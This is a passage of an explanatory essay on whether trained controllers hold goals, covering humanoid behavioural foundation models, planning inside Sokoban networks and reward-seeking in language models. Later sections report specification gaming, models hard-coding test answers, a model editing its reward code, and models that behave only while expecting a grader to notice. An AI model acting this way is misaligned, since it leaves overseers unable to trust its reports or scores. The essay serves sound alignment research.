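- The *backward map* B turns a state of the robot, such as a crouch, into 256 numbers that summarize the ways of reaching it.
- The *forward map* F takes the current state, a possible action and a command. It outputs 256 numbers that summarize where the robot will go if it takes that action and then follows that command.

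Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced this pair. Training adjusts the two maps until together they predict how much time the robot will spend in any state s′, with later time counting for less:

time in s′ ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) × ρ(s′)

The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is in the training data. Learning this prediction requires no reward, because the prediction is only about where the robot goes.

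The expected return for a reward function r is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states. With the prediction above, everything to do with the reward collects into a single list of numbers:

z_r = average of r(s)B(s) over states sampled from the training data

If the robot runs with z = z_r as its command, the expected return of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz

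During training, the algorithm tries many different commands and, for each one, pushes the policy towards actions with a high Q. Each command stands for some reward function, so when an operator writes a new reward, the policy has usually been trained on a similar one.

Training still used some ordinary rewards. Li and colleagues penalized slipping feet, jerky actions and joints near their limits, and they rewarded movements that resembled those in about 2.4 hours of recorded human motion. The penalties were the same for every command, while the reward for human-like movement depended on the command. Removing the penalties hardly changed scores in simulation but made the physical robot highly unstable.

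### A robot with three poses

Suppose a robot has only three poses, all equally common in its training data, and B needs only two numbers for each:

- standing: (1, 0)
- crouching: (0, 1)
- lying: (−1, 0)

An operator who wants the humanoid to crouch gives a reward of 1 for crouching and 0 for the other poses. The average of r(s)B(s) is then z = (0, 1/3). Rewarding only standing gives z = (1/3, 0).

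Now suppose the robot is upright and can either bend its knees, with F = (0.1, 0.6), or hold still, with F = (0.6, 0.1). (F also depends on the command, but the example keeps it fixed.) Under the crouching command, bending scores 0.2 and holding still scores about 0.03. Under the standing command, the scores swap. A policy trained to pick the higher score would, with the same weights, bend the robot's knees under the crouching command and keep it upright under the standing command.

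The engineers rescale each command to a fixed length before using it. As Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, which describes BFM-Zero's simulated predecessor, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. But in BFM-Zero, the rescaling also prevents an operator from using a larger reward to make speed matter more than the built-in penalties, because doubling the reward for speed leaves the command unchanged.

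### How well it follows new rewards

Li and colleagues wrote 24 reward functions for tests in simulation, covering standing, walking in various directions, turning, sitting, crouching, raising the arms, and combinations of these. Each step earned a reward between 0 and 1, and each episode lasted 500 steps, so no return could exceed 500.

| Version | Simulated physics | Average return |
|---|---|---|
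| Privileged | Fixed | 299.3 |
| Deployable | Randomized | 221.9 |
| Deployable, in a second simulator | Randomized | 207.3 |

The privileged version received exact values that the physical robot cannot sense. It was also trained and tested with fixed physics, so the drop of about 26% in the second row has at least two possible causes. The further drop was small in a simulator that the policy had never trained in, which suggests that the policy had not merely adapted to one simulator's physics.

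The team prompted a single trained policy on the physical robot with rewards for pelvis height, walking velocity and wrist height. The robot sat down, crouched, walked with its pelvis held low and raised its arms. Adding two reward functions adds their commands (before rescaling), so the team combined rewards to make the robot walk backwards with its arms up. The team gave no success rates for these demonstrations.

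Some of the failures come from translating the reward into a command. The translation uses a random sample of 400,000 simulated states, and a different sample can produce a different command. When the reward was for standing still, a few of the commands did very badly. With one reward for raising the arms, the physical robot raised them in visibly different ways depending on the sample.

In separate simulated tests, the team varied the length of the command vector. The average return rose from 214 with 32 numbers to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. On some of the tasks where the largest model had done poorly, the team searched directly for better commands, and the model then matched or beat the smaller ones. The policy could already do these tasks, but the averaging formula had not produced the right commands.

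### Who responds when the reward changes

BFM-Zero allows something close to the rat experiment on a robot. Suppose the G1 is crouching because an operator rewarded crouching. The operator then sets that reward to 0 and rewards standing. Until somebody recalculates z and sends it to the robot, the robot stays in its crouch, just as a racing drone's policy would not respond to a change in its reward function. Once the robot receives the new z, it stands up with no new learning.

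The complete system therefore passes the devaluation test if it includes the person or program that recalculates the command z. The policy alone does not pass, because it never receives the reward function and a new z is just another input that it learned to respond to. Training constantly varied this input. BFM-Zero extends an earlier algorithm whose training commands came from recorded motions, single states and random draws. The command is much richer than a walking robot's speed setting, but the policy uses it in the same way.

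The averaging formula doesn't compare actions either. It marks some states as valuable without predicting where any particular movement would lead. The policy produces the movements, which it learned from F during training.

Whether the controller evaluates outcomes at run time depends on how it chooses an action. Touati and Ollivier's original method assumes a limited set of actions. At run time, it calculates F(s, a, z)ᵀz for each action and takes the one with the highest value, so it compares expected returns before acting. A humanoid's joint targets can vary continuously, so scoring every possible action is impractical. Li and colleagues instead trained the policy to output a high-scoring action directly. Their F has over four times as many weights as the policy and takes privileged information, so it could not run on the robot in its present form. The published experiments do not test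 whether the policy computes a similar estimate of expected return in its own layers.

Neuroscientists have studied a simpler relative of F and B, the *successor representation*, which stores predictions of which states will follow from the present one. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) argue in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that an animal using these predictions could respond correctly to a devalued reward without planning step by step. But it would fail many tests that change where actions lead, such as blocking a passage in a maze, because its stored predictions would still include going through that passage. Passing the devaluation test is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it seems.

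BFM-Zero has a similar weakness. The command for a pose is B of that pose, so it stays the same when the robot's body changes. Li and colleagues fixed a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and told it to stand on one leg. With the usual command, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. The team then tried many other commands in simulation, and with the best one the robot stood for over 15 seconds. The network's weights were again unchanged, but finding the command took a search that evaluated outcomes.

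### Rewards that the command cannot hold

Two numbers are too few to describe three poses fully, so the toy robot also shows how a command can misrepresent a reward. The last three columns of this table give the reward for each pose that the command actually stands for, which is the closest fit that B allows:

| Operator's reward | Command z | Standing | Crouching | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for crouching | (0, 1/3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
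| 1 for standing | (1/3, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 for lying | (1/3, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 for standing and 1 for lying | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The operator who rewards standing gets a robot that also prefers crouching to lying, though the reward function gave both the same value. An operator who only wanted to stop the robot lying down would get the same behaviour. In the last row, the reward is lost entirely. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that the method loses this information and treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

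Longer commands lose less, but no practical length is enough for every reward. Touati and Ollivier proved that a perfectly trained pair of maps gives the best behaviour for any reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that such a pair needs at least as many numbers per command as there are combinations of state and action, and a robot whose joints move continuously has infinitely many. With fewer numbers, the error in the predicted return can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Zheng and colleagues also found that training may not settle on the right maps, because F, B and the policy keep changing in response to one another.

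The averaging formula can also give a poor command for a reward when another command would work well. It is a least-squares fit, which minimizes the total squared error over all sampled states. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that if only a few states earn a high reward, the fit mostly reflects the others and may rank a poor state above a good one. Their alternative starts from the same fit, then adjusts the command to separate high-reward states from low-reward ones. It improved results on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks.

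A more basic limit is that the G1 controller's backward map, B, receives only the positions and movements of the robot's own joints and body parts, as Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Jacobian Steer*. A reward for an open door depends on the door, so no command calculated from B can express it. The operator could reward an outstretched arm, but the robot would stretch out its arm whether or not a door was in front of it. One set of skills can serve many interchangeable rewards, which bears on the orthogonality thesis, but in this robot they all have to be rewards for what its own body does.

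### An outside search takes over

Swaminathan and colleagues nevertheless got the frozen BFM-Zero policy to open a door in simulation. They stopped calculating z from a reward and searched for sequences of commands that produced the right physical results. They set three tasks:

- climbing over a hurdle
- lifting a sliding shutter and getting through the opening
- carrying a cube to a door, pressing the handle down with it and pushing the door open

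People divided each task into stages and, with help from a language model, wrote a score for each stage. The shutter task has five stages. The robot must put both palms under the shutter, lift it to 75 cm, get its head and torso through, get its whole body clear, and stand up on the far side.

At each decision, the search tries 1,024 commands in a copy of the simulated scene. It runs the frozen policy for 0.8 seconds with each command and scores the results. The robot then follows the best command for 0.4 seconds, and the search starts again. This resembles model predictive control, except that the search chooses commands for a trained policy instead of motor commands.

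Random changes to 256 numbers rarely put a hand in exactly the right place. The method, which the team calls Latent Jacobian Steer, therefore starts from changes to the 29 joint targets, such as raising a wrist. It uses the policy's *Jacobian* J, a table of how much each joint target responds to each number in z, to find the change in command that comes closest to a desired change in the joints. If Δu is the desired change in the joint targets, it chooses the Δz that minimizes

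|J Δz − Δu|² + λ²|Δz|²

The second term discourages large changes to the command, and λ sets how strongly.

The team compared this with two other searches. One changed z directly, and the other added corrections to the policy's joint targets, bypassing z. Each method had ten attempts at every task:

| Search | Hurdle | Shutter | Door with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Jacobian Steer | 3 | 7 | 10 |
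| Direct changes to z | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Corrections to the joint targets | 3 | 0 | 0 |

When the team allowed retries of failed stages and tested each candidate under varied physics, Latent Jacobian Steer completed all 30 runs. Direct changes to z completed 22, and joint corrections completed 9.

### Crawling under the shutter

In its best attempt at the shutter, the search that corrected joint targets made the robot crawl through the opening with its torso on the floor. The robot passed the first four stages but never stood up again. Swaminathan and colleagues describe this as hacking the task. It is a mild case of *specification gaming*, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

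The scores for the third and fourth stages measured only whether the body had passed the shutter, so the robot could score as well by crawling as by walking. Only the fifth stage's score depended on the robot being upright. By then the robot was in a position from which the search could not recover, because the search planned less than a second ahead and scored only the current stage.

Latent Jacobian Steer used the same scores, but in the run the team illustrates, the robot crossed on its feet. It could make only movements that the frozen policy produced in response to some command, and that policy had been trained to balance and move like a person. This earlier training made up for some of what the new scores left out. Across the 65 stages that both methods completed, the robot also used about 40% less mechanical power with Latent Jacobian Steer than with the search that corrected the joints.

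It does not do so reliably. While writing the scores, the team watched trial runs and revised any definition that allowed an unintended solution. This took up to five hours per task.

### Where the goal lies

When the humanoid lifts the shutter and walks through, getting past the shutter is a goal of the search in the most demanding sense of "goal", an outcome that a running system represents and uses to choose its actions. The search has the shutter's position, a score for lifting it, and simulated results for each command it evaluates. An observer would naturally say that the humanoid's goal was to reach the other side, but its policy has no camera and no input that describes the shutter. The policy can detect the shutter only through the effect of contact on its own joints and body.

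If the designers rewrote the score to keep the shutter closed, the search would favour different commands at its next decision, but the policy would stay the same. When the team kept the shutter task and replaced the policy with SONIC, another humanoid controller, the robot did not get beyond the first stage. SONIC follows recorded motions very well, but the search could not steer it to lift the shutter high enough. So the search determines the pair's goal, while the policy largely determines how the robot moves and which outcomes it can achieve.

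The division also means that the behaviour can remain after the goal is gone. The search relies on exact simulator data, and a successful run usually takes one to three minutes, so the search cannot steer a moving physical robot. The sequence of commands it finds cannot serve as a controller either, because it was chosen for one particular course of events. To get a usable controller, Swaminathan and colleagues searched for a way to climb onto a table 75 cm high, then trained a new policy to imitate the single climb the search had found.

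The new policy climbed onto the table and stood up in 491 of 512 simulated trials with varied tables. It receives the joint targets from the next 0.9 seconds of the recorded climb and, while the table's edge is in view, the position of that edge. The search found that climb by comparing outcomes, but the policy was rewarded in training mainly for staying close to the recording, with no separate reward for being on the table. To make the robot walk round the table instead, the designers would need a new recording.

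## A Sokoban player that learned to plan

When the humanoid got through the shutter, a separate search planned the route and the frozen policy only carried out its commands. But model-free training can also produce a network that plans internally. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character must push each box on a small grid onto a target square. The character can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

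### A network shaped like the board

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained networks on levels with four boxes in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Finishing a level earned 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earned 1, pushing one off a target lost 1, and every step carried a small penalty. The training was model-free, and the team built no planning procedure into the networks.

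Their most reliable design is a recurrent network laid out like the board. It has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates a square's numbers using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels. An earlier design that simulates possible futures with a learned model solved 84% in the same set-up. When Guez and colleagues made the character stand still for a few steps at the start, the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, as if it were using the time to think. They deliberately judged planning by behaviour, so their results don't show whether the network planned or had learned very good rules of thumb.

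### Reading moves in advance

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this design. For them, planning means forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. They fitted linear probes to the 32 numbers that a layer holds for a single square, to answer two questions:

- From which direction will the character next step onto this square, if it ever does?
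- In which direction will the character next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

The answer is one of four directions or "never", and it depends on what the network does later in the level. Bush and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which is 1 only if a probe finds every case and raises no false alarms. In the middle layer, the probes' scores for the four directions were 0.82 to 0.83 for the character's steps and 0.91 to 0.93 for box pushes. Probes given only a nine-square patch of the board itself scored 0.33 to 0.42. The network had evidently already computed much of what it would do later.

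In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and probed it on hard levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

But as with the walking robots, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses this information.

### How plans form and change

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, show routes forming over successive ticks. Short segments appear beside boxes and targets, then grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Several routes can grow at once.

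The routes also change when they would cause problems. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor, the shortest way to a target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the character off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the leftmost target, which was the only one the upper box could reach. By the fifth tick, they led the other box to a different target.

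Bush and colleagues also added a wall partway through some levels, blocking the network's planned route, and the network formed a new route around it. This comes close to a fair test of goal-directed control, because walls never appeared partway through a level in training. The network did less well when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, which it took in three of the five levels shown. In the other two, it kept to the longer route.

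These examples come from levels the researchers designed by hand, so they don't show how often the network revises a bad plan. A rule based only on the current board at each step might also respond to a new wall.

### Editing the plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the team edited them. Each probe links an answer, such as "the character will step here from the left" or "never", to a direction in the network's activations. Adding this direction to the activations for a square should make the network act as if that answer were part of its plan.

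The team used 200 levels in which the character could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The unedited network took the shorter route. They added "never" to the squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

| What the edit changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits of similar size |
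|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character's path | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

Changing a few squares of the Sokoban player's plan changed the route the character followed over many moves. The probes of walking networks did not provide this kind of evidence.

Edits work less well in ordinary hard levels. In the 2024 experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, editing a box's direction produced the intended push 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. Edits to the character's direction succeeded 7% of the time, or 21% on the more generous count. The boxes' routes seem to be the main plan, with the character's steps chosen to fit them.

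### What extra thinking time buys

Bush and colleagues built levels that become unsolvable if the player acts too quickly. The character starts next to a box, which is next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target earns a point immediately but blocks access to another box and target at the far end. To solve the level, the character has to push the first box out of the way instead.

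The network needed more thinking time when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the levels with no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do the same at 14 squares. The arrows suggest why, since the path they formed grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the first move changed when that path reached the entrance.

In a similar set of 200 levels, the network solved none without extra time and most with it. The team could partly replace the extra time by adding an arrow to the network's plan to show the character stepping into the corridor. This made the network push the box aside in levels it otherwise failed. The edit changed the current move by changing a later part of the plan, which is hard to explain if the plan is only a by-product of choosing moves one at a time.

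The network also delays its moves in a way that gives it more time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the character sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step carries a 0.1-point penalty. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improves faster during them than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the team trained new networks that could also stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those networks replaced some of the circling with waiting. Six extra steps lose 0.6 points, which is worthwhile if they allow the network to solve a level worth 10 that it would otherwise fail.

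With more training, thinking time became slightly less useful on medium levels, though not on hard ones. The team speculates that the network had learned better rules for when to think. The decline on medium levels resembles the way practice turns rats' goal-directed behaviour into habit, but the experiments don't show that the same thing is happening.

### The machinery of a route

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the network builds its routes and shows that the plan can be read without probes. Each layer has 32 numbers per square, which form 32 maps of the board called channels. Many channels stand for a direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that the network will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry parts of the plan. Erasing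 the values those channels kept from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with about 10% for the other 37.

The connections between channels build a route in four stages:

1. Boxes and targets in the image switch on the squares beside them.
2. An active square switches on the next square along the route. Connections that continue straight ahead are stronger than those that turn a corner.
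3. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another route can grow.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The team tested the last two stages by intervening on the network. Where a square of the plan had faded next to a negative value, they made that value positive. In the channels for distant moves, this kept the route active 85% of the time. In one level, the network failed to backtrack and tried to send a box through a wall. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the rival directions left both routes active.

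The second stage encodes which square a push leads to, so it contains part of a model of the game. Nobody gave the network this model. The team found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

### Comparing routes without comparing rewards

There is very strong evidence that the network represents its future moves and uses these representations, and good but more limited evidence that it compares alternative plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in the full sense of generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They later found rival routes for individual boxes that are active at the same time, and a mechanism that selects between them, but the network does not seem to generate several complete solutions and rank them.

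The selection also depends on learned heuristics, such as the preference for straight lines. Moving the character by one square can change the chosen plan for no good reason. In one level, the character tries endlessly to put two boxes on the same target. The network is best described as a mixture of search and heuristics, in which the heuristics guide the search for workable routes.

There is much less evidence that the network represents the reward each plan would earn. It does estimate its total future reward, because the critic in this design is a second output of the same network. A probe of the whole board recovered that estimate almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.977. This is unsurprising, since the network was trained to produce the estimate. The estimate is also not used to choose moves. When the team probed individual squares, they found no sign of separate values for separate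 plans. They suspect that the whole-board probe mostly counts the squares the character still has to cross.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the route channels act somewhat like a value function, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. But the channels don't include the penalty for each step. The team set the network's memory so that a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target were each two squares short of complete. The network chose the longer one, although the six extra pushes lowered its score by 0.6 points. It normally prefers short routes only because they connect sooner.

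The team calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. That seems fair if the goal is to get boxes onto targets. The network represents ways of reaching this outcome and uses them to choose its moves, so it holds the goal at run time. The goal is not reward, because the frozen network, like the robot hand, could not detect a change in what its designers reward.

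### Why planning might emerge here

Sokoban may favour planning because its mistakes are permanent and lower the score only later. In the corridor levels, the hasty push earns 1 point immediately but loses the 10 points for finishing. Taufeeque and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.97 per step, so a 10-point bonus 30 steps away is still worth about 4 points (0.97³⁰ × 10). That is more than the push earns, so training favours a network that holds back. A network that makes the push can't recover by reacting quickly afterwards.

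A blind walking robot can correct most errors on its next step, and without cameras it has little information about the ground ahead. A policy that reacts well to its body's current tilt and speed may therefore score nearly as well as one that looks far ahead. Under this hypothesis, model-free training produces planning when good reactions are not enough to earn a high reward.

The effect of extra thinking time supports this. Guez and colleagues expected extra time to matter most where wrong decisions are irreversible. In the 2024 experiments, it helped more on levels with longer solutions. On levels the network solved only when given six extra steps, it otherwise placed its first box about four steps too early.

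But the design of the network matters as well as the task. Guez and colleagues also trained recurrent networks whose memory was not laid out like the board. The best of these solved only 74% of levels, and a simple one gained nothing from extra thinking time. The board-shaped design makes it easy to extend a route from square to square, and a walking robot's network has no such layout. Still, planning may not require this exact design. Taufeeque and colleagues could also read and edit plans in a network with no memory, which computes its plan from scratch in a single pass before each move.

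Permanent mistakes are not enough to make a network learn to plan either. A racing drone can't undo a crash into a gate, yet its policy probably relies on stored responses. The drone flies the same track every lap, whereas the Sokoban networks trained on up to 900,000 different levels. Variety in the training levels may matter as much as irreversibility, and so may seeing the whole puzzle from the start.

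Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave the role of the environment to future work. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on a version of Sokoban in which the character can pull boxes as well as push them. The board and the variety of levels would stay the same, but most mistakes would become reversible. If the hypothesis is right, the network's plans should be shorter or weaker, and extra thinking time should help less.

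## Language models that know what reward is

The Sokoban network plans routes for boxes, and it would keep planning them if its designers stopped rewarding finished levels. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a system trained by reinforcement learning but doesn't usually become the system's goal. Most of the robots described so far fit his argument. Language models are a harder case because they learn what reward is before anyone starts to reward them.

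### Why reward might not be the target

Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. A reward optimizer would choose a button press and a dirty floor over a clean floor and no press. The definition is about choices, so a system could meet it without representing reward internally.

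Turner's argument starts from the learning rule. When the robot earns a reward, the update strengthens the computations that led to the action, which might include recognizing rubbish, steering towards it and closing the gripper. If nothing in the network was predicting reward, the update can't strengthen such a prediction. The robot may later learn that the button triggers an update, but this knowledge alone gives it no motive to press the button. He adds that a capable robot that wants a tidy floor has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying. That last step assumes a robot that already holds a goal at run time and can reason about its own training, which is far more than anyone has found in a walking policy.

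Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward, so training that keeps whatever scores well need not produce systems that try to score well. In the earlier example of the flag that always stood at the east end of the arena, training favoured "reach the flag", "go east" and "get reward" equally, because all three produced the same movements. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on genes.

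Some theorems seem to say otherwise. They show that certain algorithms, given enough time, find the policy with the highest possible return. One of these algorithms, value iteration, keeps an estimate V of how good each situation s is, and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions, of r + γV(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that the action leads to. A large reward anywhere raises the estimate for the situations next to it, then for their neighbours, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1,000 300 steps away still adds about 49 to the estimate. Turner's example is a drug on the other side of the world. The theorem implies that everyone would set off to get it if taking it were rewarding enough.

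People don't, because the theorem assumes that the algorithm takes every situation and action into account. A system that learns by acting would have to try them all, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself. If the system never presses the reward button, it never has the experience that would teach it to press the button again.

Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which trained most of the controllers in the earlier sections. He expected similar conclusions for model-based methods, but thought that the amount of search at run time would probably matter. Search can make a controller choose actions for their predicted reward, as VIP-Loco's planner does when it ranks sequences of actions. Turner claimed only that reward optimizers are not the default, not that they are impossible. The frozen network that tracked which lever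 was giving reward is therefore consistent with his claim, though it is a problem for the stronger claim that they are impossible.

Turner also thinks a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of how good each outcome is, which is how people often read it. For example, the foot-clearance term in ANYmal's reward helped to train a robot that could cross rough ground, though nobody wanted high feet for their own sake.

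### Two replies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the main reply in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands its situation well will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to do the task. Over time, training should therefore favour seeking reward.

Suppose a model is rewarded when the programs it writes pass automated tests. The tests match the instructions in 95% of the exercises and contain a mistake in the other 5%. A model that follows the instructions perfectly passes 95% of the time, while one that works out what the tests check can pass every time. The two behave identically on most exercises, but the second consistently earns more reward on the rest.

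This weakens the argument about accompaniments, since reward and success at the intended task do differ in training if the grader makes mistakes. It does not show that training will find the second strategy, because the model has to think about the tests at least occasionally before an update can strengthen the habit. The reply also applies only to systems that can work out how people score them. A blind walking robot would gain nothing from the strategy "do whatever the reward function favours" unless it could represent the reward function.

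Another reply is that the researchers who design the system still aim for high reward, even if the system itself does not. When training gets stuck on a low score, perhaps because poor exploration keeps the system from finding a highly rewarded strategy, they treat this as a fault and change the method until the score rises.

This is a good reason not to rely on the weaknesses of current algorithms. But better training doesn't have to produce a system that seeks reward. When direct training on reward failed, ANYmal's designers succeeded by training their blind walker to imitate a teacher.

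### Thoughts that training can strengthen

A language model usually learns first to predict a huge amount of text, which is called pretraining. Later, during reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers or programs. The pretraining text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, arguments about whether AI systems will seek reward, and stories in which they do. The model can produce a thought such as "the tests probably check only the first ten cases", and if that thought leads to a higher score, the training update makes similar thoughts more likely.

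*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of spread with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is:

change in share = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀) / R

where p is the share of answers that have the trait, R₁ is their average reward, R₀ is the average reward of the other answers, and R is the overall average. This form assumes that each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward.

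Suppose 1% of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, and these average 0.6 points while the rest average 0.5. After one round of training, their share rises to about 1.2%. If the averages stay the same, it passes 50% after about 25 rounds. If the share starts at zero, it stays there, however large the scoring advantage would have been.

In one experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking* trained a policy that was just a table of probabilities. The reward depended on the quality of the actions, and some actions carried a trait that tended to go with higher quality. The trait spread anyway, almost exactly as the equation predicted, while a trait that no action displayed could neither spread nor decline.

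A walking policy starts with almost no concept of reward for an update to strengthen, and nothing in SWAQ's training, for example, gives the network one. Starting from zero is less of a barrier for a neural network than for a table, because a network can build new computations gradually. The lever network started from random weights and still learned to track reward, but it received its past rewards as an input, and the best lever kept changing.

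Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this difference. One of his original arguments was that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become a system's main goal, before the system knew about reward. He compared this with people, who care about friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. He no longer endorses that argument for language models, because they learn about reward in pretraining, before reward training starts.

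He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that a model may have read that clever AI systems try to get reward, come to regard itself as a clever AI system, and act accordingly. Another is that deliberately making a language model prioritize reward would probably be easy, perhaps as simple as telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

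### Cheating on a test without wanting the mark

Language models often cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing out the answers that the tests expect instead of a program that computes them. Many people took this as evidence against Turner. He replies that the usual name for it, "reward hacking", covers two different things. One is specification gaming, and the humanoid's crawl under the shutter was a mild case of it. The other is *reward optimization*, in which a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner thinks that nearly everything seen in practice is specification gaming, which his argument never ruled out.

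Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the behaviour from the reasoning behind it in a similar way, which gives four combinations:

| | Behaves as intended | Takes an unintended route |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reason about reward | Solves a programming task as asked | A boat in a video game goes round in circles collecting points |
| Reasons about reward | Could fake the test results, but expects a grader to notice | Fakes the test results because it expects a higher score |

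The boat has no concept of reward, so it can't be seeking reward. The model in the bottom left is more worrying than it looks, because its good behaviour depends on the belief that a grader would catch it misbehaving. Meinke's distinction differs slightly from Turner's, since a model can reason about reward without preferring it to the task, and under Turner's definition a reward optimizer need not reason about reward at all.

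Turner cites a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic as evidence that models don't care about the reward signal itself. Denison's team trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its reward. Turner reports 8 edits in 33,000 trials. Anthropic's summary of the study reports 45 in 32,768, about 0.14%, compared with none in 100,000 for a model that had not been trained on the series. Tampering was very rare by either count, which is consistent with Turner's argument, but the comparison between the two models suggests that practice at gaming made it slightly more likely.

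The experiment tested only for tampering, and a model could leave the code alone and still choose every answer for the sake of its reward. Asking the model or reading its written reasoning doesn't settle whether it does. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may mean only that X is the right answer, may be repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, or may want reward as a means to something else. Turner called for more careful tests of what a model is trying to do.

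### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what users want, a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader writes the same program as one whose goal is to help the users, so the program doesn't show which goal the model has. Psychologists had the same difficulty with rats that pressed a lever for food, and solved it by changing how much the rats valued the food. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with language models, changing what a model believes its grader will reward. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

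They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To teach each model about its grader, the team trained it further on thousands of invented documents, including blog posts, internal memos and news articles. The model then treated their contents as facts about the world. Describing the grader in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not have believed the description, or might have recognized a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

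One set of documents might describe an OpenAI grader that gives higher marks to programs with list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The documents taught the model only that the grader had this preference. They never described AI systems acting on it, because the model could then have copied them.

Changing one belief at a time did not work. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and used them. Similarly, a model that wanted only to help users might assume that users like whatever the grader likes.

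The team therefore taught one copy of each model that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred ordinary loops, and taught a second copy the reverse. If 80% of the first copy's programs used comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's did, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero.

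Because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, the team mostly reported the gap in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two copies' rates. For 80% and 30%, this comes to about 2.2.

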